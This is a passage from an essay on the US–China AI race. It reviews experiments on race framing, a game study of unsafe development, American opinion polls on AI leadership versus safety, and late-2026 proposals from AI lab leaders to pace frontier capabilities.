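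The experiment can't show what happens when people first hear that there is a race, because even the comparison group had just read that one was beginning. The two statements were also about policy preferences. Zhang and Dafoe came closer to measuring a control belief with a separate question, which asked how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on various AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48 per cent for making AI systems share human values. All are below the two-thirds that the invented table requires without inspections, although agreeing on privacy is very different from agreeing to slow down.

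*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small online experiment in which 42 members of a Telegram channel for the rationalist forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. This scenario may have raised their estimates, whereas people worried about race stories would expect it to lower them. However, with about 21 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed all but a large effect, and readers of that forum think about AI far more than most people do.

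### Playing the race as a game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) measured what people do in a race rather than what they think of one. About 340 people played in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan around a known end.

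Players often chose Unsafe even when the risk could reach 90 per cent. The researchers found no difference in caution between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although they had predicted that people would be more careful at 90. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and significant in only one of the two main models.

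Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. If one does, the patterns suggest that frightening people more about AI may do less to slow a race than convincing them that a rival will hold back. That would fit the history of *The Day After*, which made nuclear war seem more terrible without easing doubts about the Soviet Union.

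The game differs from AI development because each player risked only their own setback, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. That shared risk gives each side a reason to want the other to be careful. Players also could not sign an agreement or inspect each other. Since every pair was in a race, the experiment could not show whether calling the game a race made people reckless. Giving half the pairs the same rules under the name "joint research project" would test that.

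### What people say about competing with China

Polls show that many Americans want their country to lead in AI, and that many would give up some of that lead for safety. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Forty-three per cent (54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, while 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public seems to agree that winning the AI race should be a top national priority.

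Pew Research Center asked about leading in AI without mentioning any drawbacks. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that when Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A majority in an earlier survey by the same firm supported slowing China's AI development, so these voters did care about the competition. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar preference in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations with an interest in the result.

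A September poll for Politico found less agreement. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but that they were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable. "Slow down" may suggest a greater sacrifice than "stricter rules", which could explain why the answers differed from those in Change Research's poll.

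The Change Research and Politico polls asked whether the United States should hold back at the risk of falling behind, which resembles the outcome in which A scores 0 and B scores 3. Someone who opposes holding back alone may still want both countries to slow down together. A useful poll would offer a joint slowdown with and without inspections, and ask separately whether respondents expect China to agree and to comply. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust China's ruling party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI. In the early 1980s, Americans had similar doubts about whether the Soviet Union would keep to a nuclear freeze, yet most supported one.

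Lundgren and Tallberg found strong public support for regulation in China but no clear preference for safety over innovation. The Chinese public's views are only a rough guide to what the Chinese government will do.

People are unsure even about which country is ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent called them about equal and 33 per cent didn't know. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which most saw China as ahead, though China did worse on trust. Since stories and arguments seem to have more influence on unfamiliar questions, a film might change beliefs about who is winning more easily than it changes support for regulation.

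*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials already cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, called on the US to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that this rhetoric limits domestic regulation and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Change Research's results suggest that many voters don't accept the officials' argument, so its influence may depend more on officials than on public opinion.

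### The limits proposed in late 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that all leading laboratories would share. On the same day, the British prime minister called on nations to agree that humans must keep control.

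OpenAI would let laboratories pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures on Anthropic's behalf, but noted that OpenAI's preferred measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more capable, and inspectors using only that measure would miss the improvement.

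The leaders in *Colossus* cooperate, and the president in *The Final Reckoning* holds back. Neither film shows anyone negotiating over what to measure or who will check it, so neither helps viewers much in judging whether these proposals could work.
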